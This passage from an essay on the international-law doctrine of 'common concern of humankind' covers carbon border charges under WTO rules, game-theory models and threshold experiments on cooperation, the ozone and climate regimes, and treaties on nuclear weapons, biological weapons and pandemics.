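Under Cottier's proposal, unilateral measures must respect existing treaties, including those on trade. The main trade treaty for goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Its members may not favour one member's goods over another's or tax imports more heavily than like domestic products. An importer could argue that two identical steel bars are like products even if one mill polluted more, and that a higher charge on the bar from that mill is therefore unlawful.

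The EU could then rely on Article XX, which allows exceptions for purposes such as conserving exhaustible natural resources. According to *Of False Conflicts and Real Challenges*, a measure must pursue a legitimate objective and have a sufficient connection with it. The state also may not apply the measure as arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or as a disguised restriction on trade.

In the leading case, the United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not make trawlers protect sea turtles with a special device. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but rejected the way the United States applied the ban, because American officials had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others, and had insisted on essentially the same programme everywhere. The United States then offered talks to the countries it had left out and accepted other programmes of comparable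 effect. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban, although the talks had not yet produced a treaty. Trade law therefore already contains part of Cottier's sequence, in which a state tries to cooperate before it acts alone.

*The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* concludes that the EU's carbon border charge is broadly compatible with WTO law but does too little for poorer countries, and recommends special treatment for the least developed. Andre and Pirlot (2024), in *When Are Carbon Border Adjustment Measures Just*, go further and argue that a just charge must include different prices or exemptions for some countries, even if this causes some carbon leakage. Such exemptions are harder to reconcile with the WTO rule against favouring one member over another. Leturcq (2022), in *The European Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*, applies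 Cottier's ideas and recommends redistributing the revenue, which avoids that conflict because every importer still pays the same price.

The hypothetical 20 per cent tariff would be much harder to defend. It would normally breach the importing state's tariff commitments, and it would apply to goods with no connection to the emissions. A government might invoke the GATT's security exception, which covers an "emergency in international relations". Ahmad and Bogdanova point out that this exception does not require proportionality or any allowance for poorer countries. In this case the principle would restrain powerful states by adding conditions that the present rules lack.

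### Can a free-rider be bound without consent?

The most basic objection is that states have recognised common concerns, mostly in preambles, but have never agreed to these three duties. Cottier replies that no state has to accept the principle. He expects it to develop through "claims and responses", in which some governments assert a duty and others accept or reject it. If enough of them accept a duty, it may become customary law.

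Cottier also questions the idea of sovereignty behind the objection. Drawing on the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, he argues that rulers received sovereign power to provide peace, security and welfare. A government that cannot by itself protect its citizens from a global threat must cooperate with others to do its job. On this view, sovereignty includes a responsibility to deal with common concerns.

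This is a good argument for acting at home and joining negotiations. It is a weaker argument for enforcement, because a government's responsibility to its own citizens does not by itself give foreign governments a right to punish it. Ahmad and Bogdanova also cite the Finnish legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi, who observed that states have little use for a concept of sovereignty that cannot on its own justify their freedom to act.

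The two replies are also in tension. If states are free not to subscribe, the most determined free-riders will stay out and the third duty will not bind them. The principle would bind them if it became customary law, except perhaps those that objected persistently while it was forming, but Cottier could then no longer say that each state chose it. Measures that are already lawful, such as a well-designed border charge, avoid the problem because they do not depend on the free-rider's consent.

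### Who would do the enforcing

In theory, any state could act on the duty to enforce, but only those with large markets can impose trade penalties that do much economic harm. Critics have described environmental conditions on trade as "eco-colonialism". *Securing Compatibility of Carbon Border Adjustments* reports that Brazil, China, India, South Africa and Russia have objected to carbon border charges, arguing that they conflict with WTO law and the principle of differentiated responsibility. Russia opened a WTO dispute over the EU's charge in May 2025.

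Cottier and colleagues admitted in 2014 that the principle would "trigger economic protectionism" and that opponents would call it imperialism. They answered that trade judges routinely separate genuine measures from disguised protection. But the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a first-instance panel can now prevent a binding ruling by appealing, unless the two sides have agreed on another procedure. Without reliable review, the proposal lacks one of its main safeguards.

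Ahmad also suggests that penalties should take account of the target's level of development, and that poor countries should be as able to use them as rich ones. Rich and poor countries are not equally able to do so in the field Ahmad studied, the spread of low-carbon technology. A poor country that cannot obtain the technology might in principle impose sanctions on the countries that own it, but Ahmad and Bogdanova concede that the economies large enough to impose effective sanctions are also the biggest source of the technology.

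Retaliation is a further risk, as the airline dispute showed. Cottier expected "opposition, resistance and perhaps retaliation" from the start and hoped that the friction would push governments towards common rules. Friction is most likely to have that effect when both sides lose from the conflict and an organisation can host talks, as one could for aviation. Ahmad warns that sanctions can also destroy the trust that negotiations need and hurt third-country firms in the same supply chain. Sanctions also do not help a state that lacks the means to comply.

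### The reassessment of 2025

Ahmad and Bogdanova, who had both written doctoral theses in Cottier's project, returned to it in 2025 because governments were turning away from joint rules. They describe how authoritarian states invoke sovereignty to avoid scrutiny, but conclude that the doctrine is more relevant than ever because it offers rules for the unilateral measures that powerful states are taking anyway.

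As evidence of progress, they cite the phrase's return to the International Law Commission's atmosphere guidelines and its use in the Swiss women's case. They also cite the Paris Agreement, under which countries that trade emission reductions must report how each arrangement reflects the preamble's paragraph on common concern and human rights. Switzerland also relied on common concern before the International Court of Justice to argue for a broader duty to prevent harm, but the judges based that duty on other grounds.

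These examples support the duty to cooperate and, to some extent, the duty to act at home, but none shows a government accepting a duty to enforce. Bogdanova had proposed common concern as a legal basis for human rights sanctions, but the two authors acknowledge that the concept still lacks explicit endorsement in that field.

They respond with research by political scientists such as Antje Wiener and Wayne Sandholtz, who argue that states often contest a norm while it is taking shape and that rejection does not necessarily end it. This is true of many norms, but it makes the doctrine hard to test, because its supporters can count both acceptance and resistance as part of its development. A better sign of progress would be a government citing common concern to justify a costly measure, and affected states disputing the measure's proportionality but not the principle.

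Ahmad and Bogdanova want governments to write common concern into domestic law and into related regimes such as the WTO, and to prevent it from becoming an excuse for protectionism. They also propose linking human rights more closely to international economic law, because they assume that authoritarian states will keep needing trade rules even as they resist scrutiny of how they treat their citizens.

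## Whether the label changes what states do

Governments have called climate change a common concern since 1988. Greenhouse gas emissions nevertheless reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Lacklustre new 2035 climate targets barely make a dent in temperature projections* (2025). The label may still have helped, since emissions might have grown faster without it. Judging its effect requires some idea of how a phrase in a resolution or a preamble could influence a decision about power stations.

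### Five ways a label could matter

| Possible effect | Evidence that would show it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| It opens a domestic matter to outside comment | Governments stop dismissing criticism as interference once they accept the label | States review one another's climate policies, but under duties in treaty articles |
| It puts a problem on agendas | Talks start sooner on labelled problems than on similar unlabelled ones | Climate talks began about two years after the 1988 resolution; ozone talks began without a label |
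| It justifies institutions and reporting | Negotiators rely on the label when they create a secretariat or a reporting duty | The ozone and desertification treaties have both without the label |
| It aligns expectations | Governments expect more effort from others and increase their own | Mostly laboratory experiments |
| It gives courts and campaigners an argument | Judges reach a result they would not have reached otherwise | Some support from the Swiss women's case |

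The best evidence that the label has an effect comes from court decisions, but even there it was one reason among several. The evidence of an effect on institutions is weaker than it looks, because the 1994 convention on desertification has much the same bodies and reporting requirements as the climate convention without using the phrase "common concern".

In *Common Areas, Common Heritage, and Common Concern*, Jutta Brunnée finds that these three concepts have influenced treaty regimes more than customary law. States in such regimes can adjust their commitments over time, and they have set up compliance procedures and use them. The procedures come from treaty articles, so the label can at most have made governments more willing to accept them.

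For catastrophic risks, the label's effect on expectations could matter most. A government may be willing to pay for protection only if it believes others will too. Whether a shared statement can create that belief, and whether the belief is enough to make the government pay, depends on the incentives governments face.

### Two games with ten states

Hardin's herders were in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would gain if everyone cooperated. Suppose each of ten states can pay 6 to reduce a shared harm, and each payment gives every state a benefit of 1. If all ten pay, each receives 10 and ends up 4 ahead. But a state that doesn't pay is 5 better off than if it had paid, whatever the others do, because it saves 6 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own payment.

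In a coordination game, the best choice depends on what the others choose. Suppose each of ten states loses 20 unless all of them pay 6 each, as if ten neighbours each had to close one section of a flood wall. If the other nine pay, the last one will too, because losing 6 is better than losing 20. If even one other state refuses, paying only adds 6 to the loss. "All pay" and "none pay" are both stable, because no state can gain by changing its choice alone.

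| Game | What the other nine do | Result for a state that pays | Result for a state that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma | All pay | +4 | +9 |
| Prisoners' dilemma | None pay | −5 | 0 |
| Coordination game | All pay | −6 | −20 |
| Coordination game | At least one refuses | −26 | −20 |

Words alone do not get governments to pay in the prisoners' dilemma. A government gains 5 by keeping its money, even if a declaration convinces it that the other nine will pay. It also gains 1 from every payment it persuades another government to make, which gives it a reason to mislead. Its statements of concern are therefore poor evidence of what it will do.

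In the coordination game, a government should pay if it thinks the chance that all nine others will pay is above 30 per cent, since its payment of 6 then prevents an expected loss of more than 6. This condition is demanding, because if the nine decide independently, each must be about 87 per cent likely to pay. A joint statement can create this confidence, and governments have more reason to believe it in this game, because a state that intends to refuse gains nothing by persuading others to pay. But the statement has to be specific. "Common concern" identifies the problem without assigning payments, so a plan under which each state pays 6 would help more.

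In *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation*, Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, distinguishes treaties that appeal to states to act in the common interest, treaties whose members punish free-riders, and a few that coordinate behaviour. A preamble that only recognises a common concern is an appeal of the first kind.

States in a prisoners' dilemma could also threaten to stop contributing if anyone cheats. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) explains why this works better between two countries than among many. If Canada stopped cleaning up the Great Lakes, the United States might be better off stopping too, so its threat would be credible. In the ten-state game, by contrast, if nine states stopped contributing to punish one cheat, each would give up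 a net gain of 3. The cheat can therefore expect them to carry on, much as other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, after the United States declined to ratify it.

Barrett (1998) argues that the main constraint on cooperation is the need to deter free-riders, and that it matters less whether members keep their promises out of habit or for fear of sanctions. A state that stays out of a treaty can free-ride without breaking a promise.

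### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

Real catastrophes may combine features of both games. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how people behave when a group must do a certain amount to prevent a disaster, and when nobody knows how much is enough. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten.

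Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, whoever had bought it. In the basic version, each member lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding. The experimenters did not tell them that the game was about the climate.

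| What the students knew | Mean number of chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold changed the incentives. With a known threshold, a student whose group was one chip short could save €15 by buying it. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip within that range had only a 1 per cent chance of making the difference. It was therefore worth €0.20 to the buyer (€0.15 in reduced risk plus the usual €0.05), but an expensive chip cost €1.

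The students' promises also became less reliable. When they knew the threshold, 98 per cent gave at least what they had pledged, and the two failures each happened because one person gave far less. When only the threshold was uncertain, the average proposed target rose from 152 to 166 chips, but 82 per cent of students gave less than they had pledged. Many used proposals and pledges to try to get others to contribute, as would be expected in a prisoners' dilemma.

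Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point where cooperation breaks down. An expensive chip costs its buyer a net €0.95. If the possible thresholds span *w* chips, each extra chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15/*w*. Buying is worthwhile only if 15/*w* is at least 0.95, so *w* can be no more than about 15.8 chips.

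Another 500 students behaved much as this calculation predicts. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups out of ten made sure of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. A modest increase in scientific uncertainty, to a range of 140 to 160, was enough to make every group fail.

Governments, however, meet repeatedly and can learn from one another's conduct. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 per cent when the threshold was known to be $120, and 42 per cent when it could lie anywhere between zero and $240. Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. A vague warning did not help, while a precise one, within 10 per cent of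 the expected threshold, raised the chance to 61 per cent, although with so few groups this could have been luck.

The cost of meeting a threshold also matters. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a later experiment with 750 people. Every group met a known threshold that required half of its money. When the threshold required three-quarters, 64 per cent of groups succeeded if it was known and 28 per cent if it was uncertain.

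Students who might lose €15 are only roughly comparable to governments, which also differ far more from one another in wealth and in exposure to the danger. But the main incentive in these experiments does not depend on the size of the stakes. For most catastrophic risks nobody knows where the threshold is, and calling the risk a common concern does not help find it. If the science allowed a scientific panel to narrow that uncertainty, doing so could improve cooperation more than the label does.

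Publicizing who does their share may not be enough either. Barrett also tested a review process modelled on the Paris Agreement, in which players could name and shame one another. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, players under review made more ambitious pledges but gave barely more than players without it.

### Does the wording matter by itself?

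The climate convention aims to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared games with and without a threshold for catastrophe. Groups bought an average of 49 chips when there was no threshold, 77 when the threshold was uncertain and 151 when they knew it. Hurlstone and colleagues take the rise from 49 to 77 as a sign that talking about danger has helped the climate negotiations.

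That goes further than the design allows. The groups with an uncertain threshold stood to lose €15 each, while the others did not. Because the groups were responding to different dangers, the experiment cannot show what would happen if two groups faced the same danger but heard it described differently.

Other researchers have changed only the name of a game. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported in 2004 that about two-thirds of players cooperated in a prisoners' dilemma called the "Community Game", but only about a third did when the same game was called the "Wall Street Game". In 2012 Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar effect with the name "Stock Market Game". The effect disappeared when players moved one after the other, so that the second player knew what the first had done. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the name changed what players expected of each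 other, rather than how much they wanted to cooperate.

These results are the best experimental support for the idea that a label can align expectations. They also suggest that the effect is limited among governments. Governments know a great deal about one another's records, so a phrase in a preamble is unlikely to change what they expect from a country that has just approved new coal mines.

Survey experiments on public opinion find less effect from framing. In 2016 Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested whether Americans would support climate policy more if they read about its benefits for jobs, health or community life instead of climate risks. Across two experiments with 1,675 people, the new arguments made little difference. None of these arguments appealed to the common interest of humanity, and no published experiment seems to have tested the phrase "common concern" on voters or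 officials.

### Total effort, weakest links and single best efforts

The value of a shared statement also depends on how a public good is produced. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods chapter and in *Why cooperate?*, Barrett distinguishes three kinds of public good, which depend on total effort, the weakest link or the best single effort.

Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all states, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted. Each state can therefore benefit from other states' cuts without making its own. A label is least useful in this kind of situation, known as a prisoners' dilemma.

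Eradicating a disease requires every country to eliminate it, because any country that still has it can reinfect the rest. Smallpox eradication was close to a coordination game. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last had a strong reason to do the same, since everyone could then stop vaccinating. The programme cost about $100 million in international aid and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year.

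Smallpox eradication still nearly failed, partly because some poor countries could not afford the work. The World Health Organization's members voted to cover about a third of the aid through compulsory contributions, and the rest came from voluntary and bilateral funding. Agreeing that smallpox was a shared problem helped only because others also paid for vaccination in countries that could not afford it.

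Discovering a vaccine depends on the best single effort. An American charity funded research on both of the early polio vaccines, and the whole world benefited. A country that would gain more than the full cost of such research may fund it without any appeal to humanity's shared interests. Research on diseases that mainly affect poor countries is harder to fund, because no rich country gains enough to pay for it alone. A label such as "common concern" might help to raise money for that research from several governments, but it does not settle how much each should pay.

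### Ozone and climate

The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals that were destroying it, and they later extended the treaty to almost 100 substances. Countries have since phased out nearly all use of them. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

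They did this without calling ozone depletion a common concern of humankind. The 1985 ozone convention and the protocol both predate Malta's request to the General Assembly, and neither is among the five treaties that use the label.

The protocol restricted trade with non-members in the chemicals and in products containing them. In the ten-state prisoners' dilemma, suppose an outsider loses 1 for each member that refuses to trade with it, and ignore the members' own losses. An outsider facing nine members gains 9 from their payments but loses 9 in trade, so it ends up with nothing, whereas joining would give it 4. Joining becomes the better choice once six others have joined. *Earth stewardship* likewise describes the threat of trade restrictions as having turned a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination problem.

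In 1990 the parties also agreed to cover developing countries' extra costs of compliance. Those countries faced less ozone loss than countries nearer the poles and had more urgent things to spend money on. The funding gave them a reason to join, in addition to the penalty for staying out. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) attributes the treaty's success to equity, flexibility and accountability.

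The climate negotiations have used the label from the beginning, but the climate treaties contain no comparable trade measures. Border charges on carbon are a recent and partial substitute. Carbon Brief's *GHG emissions ‘hit record’ in 2025* gives a projection of 38.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for that year, about two-thirds more than in 1990. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported that fewer than a third of countries had submitted new 2035 targets by November 2025.

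If governments kept their current pledges, warming would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C, compared with projections of more than 3°C at the time of the Paris Agreement. The agreement may be part of the reason for the drop, but the price of solar panels has also fallen steeply in the years since.

In January 2026, the month the United States left the Paris Agreement, President Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the climate convention itself. That withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice. e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* cites a UN estimate that leaving Paris and reversing American climate policy will add about 0.1°C to global warming.

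### Why two cases cannot isolate the label's effect

Comparing ozone with climate cannot show that trade measures work and labels do not, because the two problems differ in many other ways. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several advantages of the ozone problem: an easily understood harm, scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes for the chemicals, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Influential states had good reason to act even if others did not. Replacing a refrigerant is also much easier than replacing the fuels that supply most of the world's energy. With two cases and at least six differences, nobody can work out how much each difference contributed.

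The difficulty of a problem may also determine which words governments choose. They have little need for a general statement of concern when they can agree on strict limits, but such a statement may be all they are willing to sign when they can't. Labelled problems would then have worse results on average even if the label helped, just as people who see a doctor tend to be less healthy than those who don't.

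Comparing more similar treaties would help. The conventions on biodiversity and desertification both date from the early 1990s, came out of the same UN summit process and have similar institutions, but only the biodiversity convention uses the label. Its parties set twenty targets for 2020 and fully met none of them. Land degradation has also continued, so neither treaty has had much success to explain.

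The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in 2026. The agreement's preamble kept the "common concern" label throughout, and each reversal followed an election that changed the presidency. Whatever support the label gave to American climate policy, it was not enough to keep the country in the agreement when the government changed.

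## How states have framed nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate engineering

Treaties that use the phrase "common concern" deal mostly with damage that builds up over decades, but a nuclear war or an engineered virus could kill millions of people far faster. Although governments have negotiated over such dangers since 1946 and often invoked the interests of all humanity, none of the main treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons or pandemics describes its subject as a common concern of humankind.

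### The plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy on atomic energy. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) came out in March and soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

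*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that inspection alone could not work. If every country ran its own uranium mines and reactors, each would suspect the others of hiding a bomb programme, and inspectors would have to outwit rival governments everywhere. The report therefore recommended transferring "intrinsically dangerous" activities from nations to an international organisation "responsible to all peoples". This Atomic Development Authority would control uranium supplies and run the plants that made bomb material. Nations could still do safer work, such as producing radioactive tracers for hospitals.

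International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise, because a national uranium mine would itself have been a breach. An inspector who found one would not have had to work out what the uranium was for. The idea resembled the common heritage regime that states later created for the seabed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He called for "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous activities and added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the control system was working.

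Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign inspectors and stop its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. The consultants had seen a similar problem with scientific knowledge. The authority could not function unless the Americans shared some of what they knew, but any disclosure could speed up a rival's work on a bomb.

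In July, while the talks continued, the US Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further in the Security Council. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, writes that people came to see the rift as both a cause and a consequence of the Cold War. The American and Soviet governments both accepted that atomic war threatened everyone, but they disagreed about which of them should be vulnerable during the transition. An appeal to all peoples could not settle that disagreement.

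### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that governments spread nuclear materials and expertise widely for peaceful use, with recipients promising not to build bombs. This was almost the reverse of the Baruch Plan, which would have concentrated both in one international body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote the sharing Eisenhower had proposed and to check that nobody abused it.

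The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the exchange into a general bargain. Its preamble refers to "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war", but its articles divide states into the five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 and all others.

| Article | Whom it binds or benefits | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | They may not transfer nuclear weapons or help others to make them |
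| II | All other parties | They may not make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | All other parties | They must accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material |
| IV | All parties | They have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy |
| VI | All parties | They must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament |

Under Article III, a government declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts, measure samples and install seals and cameras. The agency assumes that a first bomb needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium, so it must detect small losses. The system is feasible because bomb material is scarce. Making it takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant, or many centrifuges, and few countries export the equipment. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the exporters formed a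 group to coordinate their export controls.

Inspectors also missed a large secret enrichment programme in Iraq, a party to the treaty, and discovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War, although it was run partly at sites they visited regularly. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places, but each state decides whether to accept it. In North Korea, inspectors found discrepancies in the plutonium accounts in 1992. The government eventually expelled them, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

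Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, though President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five might have them within about a decade. American security guarantees helped limit the spread by giving countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to want their own bombs.

The treaty has done much less to restrain the five. Chesterman quotes the IAEA's own history, which describes the agency as "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold War arms race. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, tried to enforce the duty to negotiate by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three of their cases, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall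 Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

### The treaty that spoke for all humanity

Frustration with Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty led to a campaign that focused on what nuclear weapons do to people. In 2010 the parties to the treaty, including the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted conferences at which doctors and scientists explained, for example, that no relief organisation could cope with the casualties from a single explosion over a city. The United States and Britain attended the last conference, in Vienna in December 2014.

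The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations on a ban, but 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. The Netherlands, the only NATO member present, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. Article 1 bans parties from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. According to the preamble, the risks of nuclear weapons "concern the security of all humanity" and all states share the responsibility to prevent their use. This wording is closer to the idea of common concern than that of any other weapons treaty.

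None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to" it, and that they considered it incompatible with nuclear deterrence. They also denied that it could contribute to customary law, presumably so that nobody could later say they had acquiesced.

The ban's supporters expect it to work slowly, by making nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical ones. Some pension funds and banks have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. But nearly all of the ban's more than seventy parties had already renounced these weapons under the earlier treaty. The ban offers a nuclear-armed state nothing in exchange for its arsenal, and it leaves for later the choice of which body would verify that the warheads were gone. A government that believes its bombs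 protect it from a rival has little reason to disarm first, as in 1946.

### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is framed in terms at least as universal. In its preamble, the parties say they are acting "for the sake of all mankind" and that using germs as weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Article I obliges them "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire such weapons. Nearly every state has joined, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

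Agreement on biological weapons was easier partly because they seemed dispensable. President Nixon had renounced the American programme in 1969, when the United States already had a nuclear deterrent and its military doubted that such weapons would be useful in battle.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A party that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet authorities blamed the deaths on tainted meat, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

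States negotiated an inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 to 2001. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats but might expose commercial secrets and defensive research. The objection was partly self-interested, but biological weapons are hard to inspect for. A vaccine factory and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and someone who has destroyed a stock of bacteria can regrow it from a tiny sample. Biology also has no equivalent of plutonium, which nuclear inspectors can measure and track.

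Russia tried the complaint procedure in 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting weapons laboratories in Ukraine. In the Security Council, only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The treaty's parties set up a working group on compliance and verification later that year.

### Pathogens and the price of sharing them

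Members of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks prompted by COVID-19. In the preamble (WHO, 2025), the parties recognise that the international spread of disease is "a global threat" requiring the widest possible cooperation, and in the same paragraph they reaffirm the sovereignty of states in public health. They also call unequal development in controlling disease a "common danger", a phrase from the organisation's 1946 constitution. Article 3 refers to the "common interest" in a better prepared world.

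The duties are cautious. Each party "shall progressively strengthen" prevention and surveillance, subject to its resources and its own law. The United States and the European Union wanted more ambitious surveillance duties, but African governments objected that these would be unaffordable and unfair, according to GHTC (2025), a coalition that promotes research on health technologies. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* cites a clause that denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccination mandates.

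Neither the Pandemic Agreement nor the Biological Weapons Convention fully addresses an engineered pandemic. The Pandemic Agreement covers laboratory safety and security only briefly, in lists of what governments should include in their prevention plans, health systems and research policies, and the parties merely recall the convention in the preamble. The convention bans deliberately creating a plague, but no one carries out inspections to check that states comply.

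The Pandemic Agreement's main bargain concerns natural outbreaks. Laboratories need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus to develop vaccines, and the countries where the virus appears want a share of the products. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples abroad after a foreign company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians could not have afforded. The dispute led to a 2011 arrangement under which manufacturers promise the World Health Organization part of their output in a flu pandemic. Article 12 would extend the principle to other diseases. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make available about 20 per cent of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produce, at least half of it as a donation.

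Governments left the details of pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) to an annex, and the WHO Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature without it. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex. They received another year in May 2026, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), written for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation in Germany.

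The hardest question is when a company's obligations begin. In December 2025, more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts that would tie access to pathogens to enforceable duties from the outset. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that such contracts could slow early research and drive scientists to obtain material elsewhere. By July, two models were under discussion. In the African model, countries or regions keep control of samples and raw data, and users must accept binding terms to gain access. The EU's model links existing laboratories and databases through shared rules, with different conditions for different kinds of access.

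Positions hardened in the autumn. An EU negotiator warned that "ideological polarisation" could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). Days later, almost all the regional groups that spoke at the opening of the next round called for binding contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

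The UN General Assembly then adopted a political declaration urging the negotiators to finish. The negotiators had still not agreed when they met again on 2 November. In Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026), Pakistan's delegate says that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back". On 13 November the governments repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

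Withholding a virus may give countries less bargaining power than the African proposal implies. Love (2026) makes this argument in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, written for Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines. The American company Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine without a sample of the virus, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the genome in January 2020. Manufacturers can often get a pathogen from another source, and tracing who used which sequence may be impractical. Love proposes that governments impose the sharing duties when they authorise and buy the products.

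That lever would be more reliable, but it belongs to the governments with the largest medicine markets, which need it least. The United States, which has the biggest of those markets, stopped negotiating in January 2025 and left the World Health Organization a year later.

### When the remedy becomes a second danger

Climate engineering means deliberately altering the climate to offset global warming. In ocean fertilisation, ships add iron to seawater so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. In solar geoengineering, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet as large volcanic eruptions do. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled it by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

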